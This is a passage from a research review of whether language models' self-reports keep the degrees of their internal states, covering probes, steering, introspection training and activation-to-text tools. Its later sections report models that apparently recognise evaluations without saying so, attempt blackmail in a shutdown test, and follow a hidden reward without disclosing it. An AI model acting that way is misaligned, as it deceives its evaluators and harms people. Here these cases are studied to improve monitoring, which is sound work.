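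This weakens the March version's causal argument, because steering while the model reads and answers the question can directly push the digits up or down. Such steering shows that the rating depends on the direction at the moment of answering, but leaves open whether the model used its earlier state.

The effect was also not always specific to the probes. In the 3B and 1B Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi repeated the steering along 20 random directions of the same length. The probe direction moved the rating more than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the 1B model, the interest probe moved the interest rating by 0.70 points, while random directions moved it by up to 3.83. Across all eight models, steering with the probes changed the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the probes' directions usually affect the ratings, though other directions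 often do too.

### Which state does a rating follow?

If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three probes. Even after the question, when the associations were strongest, the matching probe ranked first among a rating's correlates in only 9 of 32 cases and last in 10. Random matching would put it first in 8 cases on average. In Llama 3B, the focus rating rose by 0.67 standard deviations per standard deviation of the wellbeing probe, but by only 0.03 per standard deviation of the focus probe.

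The ratings tracked the right state slightly better than chance. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 weaker than its association with the strongest of the other three. Random assignment gave a gap of 0.15, and the difference was statistically significant. Similarity between the probes' directions explains little of the confusion. It accounted for 3% to 11% of the variation in the associations with the wrong probes, depending on how similarity was measured.

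Some of the ratings seem to reflect the same general impression. Wellbeing and focus ratings correlated at 0.42, and interest and focus ratings at 0.44, while the corresponding probe scores before the question were almost uncorrelated. The tone of the conversation could be a common source, as the model's ratings of the user suggest. The model's rating of its own focus was more closely associated with its rating of the user's focus (0.38) than with its rating of the assistant's (0.31). For the other three states, its self-rating was more closely associated with its rating of the assistant, but only by 0.04 to 0.13.

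Larger models gave less similar ratings to different states, but the ratings were only weakly associated with the model's state before the question in every size tested.

### Why did the two versions disagree?

Both versions compared ratings with the reply before the question, so that choice does not explain why their results disagree. The next table shows the March correlations and the October associations for six cases. The March figures are rank correlations over all conversations and turns, while the October figures are standardised slopes adjusted for turn, so the units differ.

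| Model and state | March, before the question | October, before the question | October, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B, interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3B, focus | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3B, impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B, wellbeing | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Llama 8B, interest | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The subject of the conversation is probably one factor. A conversation about burnout may lower both the probe score and the happiness rating, while one about a murder mystery party may raise both. This shared influence appears as agreement in the March correlations. The March first-turn check removed drift over time but kept the differences between topics. The October analysis was done within conversations and adjusted for the turn, which removes most of the drift and the topic differences.

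That cannot fully explain the difference, because Martorell and Bianchi also compared different conversations at the same turn, much as the March version had done, and found average correlations of only 0.08 to 0.13 before the question. The March figures for Llama 3B at the first turn were 0.26 to 0.65. Llama 3B may be unusual among the eight models, or the new set of conversations may have mattered. The March procedure explicitly stopped before the question, yet in four of the six cases its correlations resemble the October associations after the question. This might suggest that the March probe scores somehow included the question, but wellbeing in Llama 8B does not fit the pattern.

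The October version is the better guide because it tested more models, read the probes at several points and separated the effects of steering by position. In the March version, the expected-value rating removed the rounding but could not ensure that the recovered variation came from the state named in the question. The printed ratings were quantized, and removing the quantization revealed substitution.

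A low correlation could also result from the weak probes, since a rating could follow a real internal state that these four directions measure poorly. Poor measurement less easily explains why asking about length moves a mood probe as far as asking about mood.

### Self-ratings in Anthropic's welfare assessments

Anthropic asks its models for numeric ratings when it assesses their possible welfare, and publishes the results in system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 conducted about 40 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's circumstances. Where a question touched on a potentially negative aspect, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

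Its average rating was 4.51, compared with 4.43 for Claude Mythos Preview, 4.38 for Opus 4.8 and 3.5 to 3.6 for older models. The differences between the recent models are much smaller than the effect of the interviewer. When Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model positively and others to lead it negatively, the average rating differed by 0.85 points. The average also doesn't show how coarse the answers are, because a model that alternated between 4 and 5 would average 4.5, and so could one that used the whole scale.

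Anthropic compared the ratings with readings from 57 emotion probes, taken at the token that opens the reply containing the rating. The strongest rank correlations for Mythos 5 were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". The signs make sense, but picking the strongest of 57 correlations exaggerates the agreement. Anthropic also took the readings after the request for a rating, which is where Martorell and Bianchi found the closest association, so they can't show whether the rating reflects the model's state earlier in the interview.

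The way of asking affected these probes too, making them more positive when the prompt introduced the question as part of an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team. Anthropic has evidence that the emotion representations influence behaviour, but cautions that they also respond to surface meaning and context. It examined the transcripts where ratings and probes diverged most and found no clear case of the model suppressing an internal state, but says a confident conclusion would require a better understanding of how these representations relate to self-reports.

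Ratings also depend on the character the model is playing. Anthropic took three transcripts of simulated therapy sessions in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual assistant persona, then asked the interview questions at the end. The ratings were more negative than in the standard interviews. Anthropic reports that such drift is rare in Mythos 5, so the standard interviews may still describe most conversations.

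Mythos 5's output repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against its internal states. In 99% of responses, the model wrote that it could not tell accurate self-perception from a convincing imitation. Anthropic doubts that the growing scepticism of its recent models comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that they may have learned it from discussions in their training data.

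Anthropic's other system cards from 2026 take a similar approach. The April card for Mythos Preview lists two methods, one using self-reports and behaviour and the other using emotion probes. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's view of its circumstances as "stable and mildly positive". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that self-rated sentiment was in line with other recent models and highly consistent across interviews. Unlike the June card, it has no separate section on emotion probes in the interviews. Without a comparison between ratings and probes, consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since Llama 3B's printed focus ratings were perfectly consistent too.

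## Do statements of intent and motive keep their degrees?

A model can favour an option slightly or strongly, and can give one reason more weight than another. When asked about its motives, it may report these degrees, or it may only name the option it favours and the reasons it considered.

The evidence covers both traits and current intentions. A trait is a tendency that persists across tasks, such as a readiness to take risks. A current intention belongs to one task and can change while the model works on it. Most studies of motives concern traits, which a model could learn as facts about itself and repeat without drawing on its present state. Such stored facts are much less help in reporting what the model intends partway through a new problem.

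### Stating the weight of a reason

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models numerical preferences and then asked the models to state them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The agent always chose the option with the higher score:

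score = Σ weight × rescaled attribute value

The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used a regression to infer the weights that best explained those choices. The inferred weights correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily they weighted each attribute.

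The researchers then used introspection training, in which the models practised stating the correct weights for half the agents, and tested them on the other half. To see whether this training transferred, the researchers also introduced 100 new agents. The models had no trained preferences for these agents, so they had to rely on their own assumptions about what each would like.

| Correlation between stated and inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
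|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before introspection training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after introspection training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before introspection training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after introspection training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense cannot explain the results for trained preferences. When the original models, without that training, answered the same questions, their stated weights correlated with the trained models' inferred weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The gains from introspection training are harder to interpret because the prompt did not explain what a negative weight meant. The training may partly have taught the models how to use the scale.

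The correlations also do not show that the models report degrees, because a model with only two labels could match all the results for trained preferences. Suppose a model states 80 for every positive weight and −80 for every negative one. If the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, its reports correlate with them at 0.87. The correlation falls to 0.74 if the model gets the sign wrong 7% of the time, regardless of the size of the weight, and to 0.54 if it gets the sign wrong 19% of the time.

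Plunkett and colleagues do not count how many different weights the models stated, so it is unclear whether the answers cluster around a few values. They also averaged ten reports per agent, which can hide rounding. For example, six reports of 80 and four of 60 average 72. A better test would use only the attributes with positive weights and check whether the individual stated weights rise with the inferred ones.

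In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model learned to make the choices long before it could describe them. At an early checkpoint, its inferred weights correlated with the true ones at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with the inferred ones at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, without any training on self-reports. However, a model could reach 0.83 by stating only the sign of each weight.

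In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stated weights were negatively correlated with inferred ones. Quantization cannot explain this, since it preserves the order of the weights.

Where a model stores its preferences may matter more. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports matched its choices much better than when they also trained later layers. They suggest that the model can put preferences into words only if it stores them in early enough layers. If so, a model could have finely graded preferences and still misreport them because the reporting stage cannot access them.

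### A recalled fact or a current state?

Even an exact report may not describe the computation behind a choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning could have changed what a model knows about its preferences, so that it recalls a fact about itself when asked. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* explains that this matters for safety because training cannot supply such facts for every context, so stored self-knowledge such as "I am risk-seeking" may fail in unfamiliar situations.

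Reports can also draw on the wrong internal signal. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on information correlated with it rather than the signal itself. Training on interventions reduced this substitution.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for such cases by testing whether the same parts of a model drive its choices and its reports. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences, but only one reported them accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each weight added in fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied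 most on layer 38 in both groups, as did choosing in the accurate models, but choosing in the inaccurate models relied most on layer 49.

This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups overlap, so a low score does not prove that a particular model's reports are wrong. The test also does not measure how finely graded the reports are.

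### Tendencies acquired in training

Plunkett and colleagues built on *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as making risky choices, without naming it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy. But a model needs only two labels to call itself risk-seeking or risk-averse.

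Numerical self-ratings could show whether a stronger tendency produces a higher report. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused the risk experiment with a prompt that asked for a number from 0 ("completely risk-averse") to 100 ("completely risk-seeking"). They scored each answer only as self-aware or not, and all of the fine-tuned model's answers counted as self-aware. A model could get that score by always answering 95, so the result doesn't show whether the ratings followed the model's willingness to take risks.

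Bozoukov and colleagues also produced the same self-descriptions by adding a single steering vector instead of fine-tuning. Researchers could directly test whether the self-descriptions keep their degrees by varying the vector's strength and comparing the ratings with the model's choices, but the paper does not give ratings at different strengths.

### Self-ratings and behaviour at rising doses

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, varied the strength of steering. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two gambling tasks, one of which was deciding how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. The models also filled in questionnaires on personality and on willingness to take risks. The researchers steered the models the same way during the tasks and the questionnaires.

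They built steering directions from several sources. The table gives the median effect for each source, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted effects above 3.5 standard deviations as real.

| Source of the steering direction | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
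| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Directions built from descriptions of people changed what the models reported but not what they did. The reverse was true of directions built from the models' own choices, which changed behaviour more at higher doses but still did not reliably change self-ratings.

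Task instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a general preference for larger quantities. After the researchers removed those cues from the steering directions, 32% of that effect remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues took the ratings from the probabilities of the possible answers, so the labels on the questionnaires cannot explain these results. The self-ratings mostly followed something other than the state that drove the choices. The researchers also combined two directions to push reported and actual risk-taking opposite ways, and 69% to 89% of these combinations worked.

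Questionnaires also predict behaviour poorly when models aren't steered. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 instruction-tuned models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

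The comparison with people is a weak test of accuracy, because a model could describe its traits correctly even if they affect its behaviour differently than in people. Han and colleagues also analysed each model separately, using variation across prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. Instruction-tuned models' trait scores varied 40% to 45% less than base models', which left less variation to compare with behaviour. The effect of the agreeableness prompt is better evidence, because the prompt clearly changed the self-reports.

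### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models do better when they predict a simple property of a single answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, for example, the second character of their reply to a prompt, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They fine-tuned each model on records of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same records for comparison. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time.

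This experiment provides some of the best evidence that self-predictions can keep degrees. Suppose a model asked to name an animal would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it were asked to predict the second character of its answer, a perfectly graded self-prediction would be "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled real and predicted answers 20 times each and compared their frequencies. On one such task, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they gave no direct information about how likely the alternatives were.

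Each prediction is still a single label, and the degrees appear only over many samples. The ability is also narrow. Models predicted properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, no better than guessing the most common answer. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy, with 74.5% accuracy against GPT-4o's 76.5%.

Models are much worse at predicting how often they will behave in a given way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models about their behaviour under various conditions, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer on a given subject when a user pushed back. Across nine tests, the predicted rates correlated with the measured ones at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them what "capable AI agents in general" would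 do gave a correlation of 0.28.

On two of the tests, the models denied the behaviour almost every time, which looks like extreme quantization. On PropensityBench, one of the two, direct self-reports had zero correlation with behaviour. Asking about AI agents in general raised the correlation to 0.26, and asking which of two situations made the behaviour more likely raised it to 0.21. The models therefore had graded information that direct questions about themselves did not bring out. That information was probably general knowledge about AI systems, though, since the models' answers about themselves predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own.

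*Me, Myself, and π*, by contrast, reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do. Part of the disagreement may come from what the models have to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model asked about a single answer can compute that answer internally as it responds, but that no single run represents a rate across many situations. If they are right, a model asked for such a rate may have no graded internal state to report.

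### How strong is a current intention?

Researchers can measure the strength of a model's current intention. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a grid to find a key and unlock a door. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose one of four moves and recorded the probability of each. On average, the move it eventually made had a probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The pattern was almost the same before the model had named any move as its decision, so the model was not just repeating a decision it had already written.

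The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also explicitly stated its commitment in writing, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before that statement. A reader cannot tell from a sentence that only names the move whether its probability was 60% or 99%. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also uses the model's scores for possible answers, rather than a self-report, to find when a preference becomes stable.

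Neither study compares these measurements with the model's own estimate of how strongly it intends to act, so there is very little evidence on whether such estimates preserve differences in degree. Researchers can use activations to detect states that a model leaves out of its answer, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, but detecting a state doesn't show whether the model reports its strength accurately.

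Asking a model about an intention can also change it. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated intentions for a task matched their behaviour only within the same session, and note that a model's behaviour may follow the answer it has already given. Okcu and colleagues found a strong influence of this kind when they inserted reasoning from a different decision. The model's forced choices tended to follow the inserted text.

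To avoid this problem, researchers could copy the model's reasoning up to some point and continue it in two runs. In one, they would force a choice and record the probability of each move. In the other, they would ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to choose each move. They could then check the ratings for jumps that don't appear in the probabilities.

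## How much survives when activations are translated into words?

A label, a rating or a "yes" limits how much a model can convey about its state. If the limit came from language itself, longer answers would help little, because even a full paragraph would reduce graded states to a few categories. Researchers at Anthropic have built tools that turn a model's activations into text, and these tools bear on whether language is the limit.

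These tools translate the model's activations from outside, so their output is not a self-report. A good translation shows how much information about the activations can be put into words, but it doesn't show that the model could write the same words about itself.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models in pairs. The first model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h from the model under study and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

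loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a closer match. The researchers score each pair by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect copy.

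Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the pairs on these descriptions and the matching activations. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

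A paragraph can therefore carry much of what distinguishes one activation from another. This fits the entropy bound, since even at 3 bits per token, 500 tokens can carry 1,500 bits, far more than a single rating or a yes-or-no answer.

### What the variance score leaves open

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) can be high even when descriptions don't preserve degrees. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a description labels it only as low or high. A reconstructor that outputs 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high" explains 75% of the variance. With k labels covering equal ranges, the share is 1 − 1/k², so three labels give 89%. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 could therefore come from descriptions that reduce many graded quantities to two labels.

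The score also covers the whole vector, so a quantity that accounts for 1% of the variance could disappear from the description and lower the FVE by only 0.01.

The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 before passing it to the verbalizer. This discards the activation's overall magnitude but preserves its direction, which can still reflect the strength of a particular concept. If someone adds a concept vector at right angles to an activation, the sum tilts toward the concept by 27 degrees when the added vector is half as long as the activation, 45 degrees when it is equally long and 63 degrees when it is twice as long.

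Because the two models are trained together, they could also develop a private code, in which word order or odd phrasing carries details that no human reader would notice. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished pairs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

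### Invented details

The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make them less common. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention.

A verbalizer can add detail that the activation lacks, which is almost the opposite of coarse reporting. The activation may encode only the general topic, and the verbalizer then writes a specific title. A reader who assumes the activation is as precise as the wording will overestimate how finely graded the state is.

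Two checks give partial evidence of whether a claim in a description is true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.

The verbalizer can also draw on its own knowledge. In one test, the researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The verbalizer's descriptions of this model's activations sometimes named the Oxford study, although its training as a verbalizer did not include those documents. The researchers interpret this as the descriptions revealing latent knowledge. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's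 own weights rather than from the activation.

### Editing the description to change the model

Researchers can edit a description to test whether it captures something the model uses. They run the original and edited text through the reconstructor, then steer the model with the difference between the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

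That edit contained the word the researchers wanted, so it may simply have made "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

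Both edits replace one category with another. They are good evidence that the descriptions can identify which state the model is in, but they do not test whether changing "slightly" to "strongly" would have a proportionate effect.

### Words with weights

Another tool reads activations as weighted lists of single words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each input. Here the input is an activation at some layer, and the output is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The researchers average these matrices over 1,000 prompts:

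J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The logit lens is the same calculation without J. The averaging separates what an activation generally makes a model likely to output from what the model happens to output in one context. The result is a direction for each vocabulary token at each layer.

An activation's J-space component is the closest match to it that researchers can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. This component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a large effect on what models say. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the concept the model had chosen for another, using either the J-space part of each concept's vector or the rest:

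| Part of the concept vector swapped | Share of its variance | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Everything else | About 93% | 5% of trials |

Variance is therefore a poor guide to what a model can report. In principle, a natural language autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance in activations (an FVE of 0.8) could miss the whole J-space component.

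Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Swapping the word the model was about to report had a weak but positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

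### A quantity in the word list

The weights in J-space vary continuously, so a list of words can in principle preserve degrees that a single word loses. In the best example, Gurnee and colleagues told a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the highest-scoring words in the J-lens included "forty", 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". But depending on the wording of the instruction, the top number matched the true length in only 14% to 56% of cases in Claude Opus 4.5.

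A quantity can guide a model's behaviour without appearing in J-space. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 only to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no number words appeared in the J-lens. When they asked for the line length, number words appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties in J-space changed that answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. Results were similar across 11 passages.

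The report and the behaviour therefore used different versions of the same information. A finely graded quantity could guide what a model does, while its answer depends on a separate copy that it forms only when asked. If the copy is less precise, the gradation is lost before the model chooses a word.

Other graded inputs may turn into categories. One version of a user message mentioned taking 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and another mentioned 8,000. The J-lens gave "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the first dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the second. With only two data points, we can't tell whether the weights on these words would change gradually between those doses.

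### How many concepts fit?

J-space holds only a limited amount at a time. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at one token. That count overstates the number of separate ideas, because several words can describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in J-space at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category through its members.

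Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory that inspired the study, compare the 25 active vectors with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. They suspect that the true content is closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of independent ideas. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the J-lens also undercounts, because it misses concepts that have no single-word token.

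These limits apply to how many concepts are available to report, not to how finely each one is graded. A model could hold only one concept at a time and still represent that concept's strength precisely.

### Does a concept enter all at once?

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a theory in which information becomes available for report when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can access. This entry, which they call ignition, is sudden and all-or-nothing. If language models worked the same way, a yes-or-no report of whether a concept is present might be faithful.

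Gurnee and colleagues looked for ignition by blending two words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for a country with a mixture of two countries, A and B:

mixture = (1 − α) × B + α × A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for pure B toward its value for pure A. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, it stayed near its value for pure B and then switched abruptly to near its value for pure A. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and the measure did not depend on the J-lens.

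This is stronger evidence for stepped internal states than Aravindan and Kejriwal's rankings of answer options, because the researchers controlled a graded input and recorded a graded measure of the response. But a point halfway between two countries does not represent a degree of anything, and when a text describes a visit to one country, it makes sense for a model to settle on one. A confidence of 60%, by contrast, is a meaningful value that a model might need to keep.

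Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition for J-space resembles ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". After seeing the blending experiment, they added that J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none choice between the two possibilities, but they kept their original judgement.

In Dehaene and Naccache's view, a concept is either in the workspace or not, but its intensity can vary once it is there. A "yes" would then leave out only the intensity, which a rating could supply. To test for ignition, they propose showing a model an image at many levels of contrast. Activity in early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while J-space should switch on at a threshold. At that threshold, repeated runs should fall into two groups.

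The blending study's results partly match this last prediction. For the most ambiguous mixtures, responses in the middle and late layers fell into two groups, especially in J-space. But the groups came from different prompts, so part of the split may reflect which country suited each sentence better.

### Awareness of being evaluated

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and may behave better as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 by having the verbalizer describe the activations at 50 tokens sampled from each response. They flagged a response if any of its descriptions referred to an evaluation. A second model judged whether a description did so, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions.

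The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering toward evaluation awareness raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the share. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the share or left it unchanged in 11 evaluations, although several of the differences could have been noise.

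The method also misses some cases in which a model suspects a test. In one scenario, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated this. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion.

The J-lens found related signs in Sonnet 4.5, producing "fake" and "fictional" as the model read a similar scenario. Removing the directions for such words cut mentions of a test from 71% to 3% of responses, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. Nanda accepts that the words are informative but doubts what the removal shows, because it may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what the model writes may affect its later behaviour.

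### Can degrees of belief be recovered?

These experiments show that the measure moves in the right direction, but they don't show how strongly a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% chance to being evaluated, and they recommend the measure only for comparing conditions.

The flagging rule is one reason, because it turns 50 descriptions into a single yes or no. If each description had the same independent chance p of mentioning an evaluation, the chance of a flag would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰:

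| Chance per description | Share of transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 99% |

Above about 5%, large differences between transcripts would almost vanish. Counting how many of the 50 descriptions mention an evaluation would preserve more of those differences.

In three evaluations, the share of flagged transcripts fell steadily as the researchers steered the model more strongly away from evaluation awareness. This suggests that, at least on average, the descriptions respond to more than two levels of the state. But as with detection rates for injected concepts, the average could change smoothly even if individual cases have sharp thresholds.

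The wording of a single description might show more, for example if "suspects a test" went with weaker awareness than "knows this is a test". But the warm-start instructions told Opus 4.5, which saw only the text, to use terms like "often" and "typically" where a model would be uncertain. The verbalizer may therefore have learned to hedge when a passage looks ambiguous, whatever the activation contains. Researchers could check whether the wording tracks strength by steering at several known strengths and asking readers who don't know them to rank individual descriptions.

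Activation oracles, a more direct method, are language models trained with supervision to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model it came from is aware of being evaluated. This training needs examples whose answers researchers already know, which are hard to get for degrees of belief. Researchers could still ask an oracle for a number from 0 to 100, but it might favour 90 and 95, as other language models do.

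Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. The oracles also produced confident but made-up answers. When the researchers asked one about a model's response on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to recognise than the verbalizer's, because the question gives an oracle material for a plausible answer.

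## Can prompts or training make self-reports finer?

Changing the prompt or the model can make self-reports finer in three separate ways. The reports may use more values, rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, or follow an internal measure more closely. Adding a random decimal to every confidence rating would achieve only the first.

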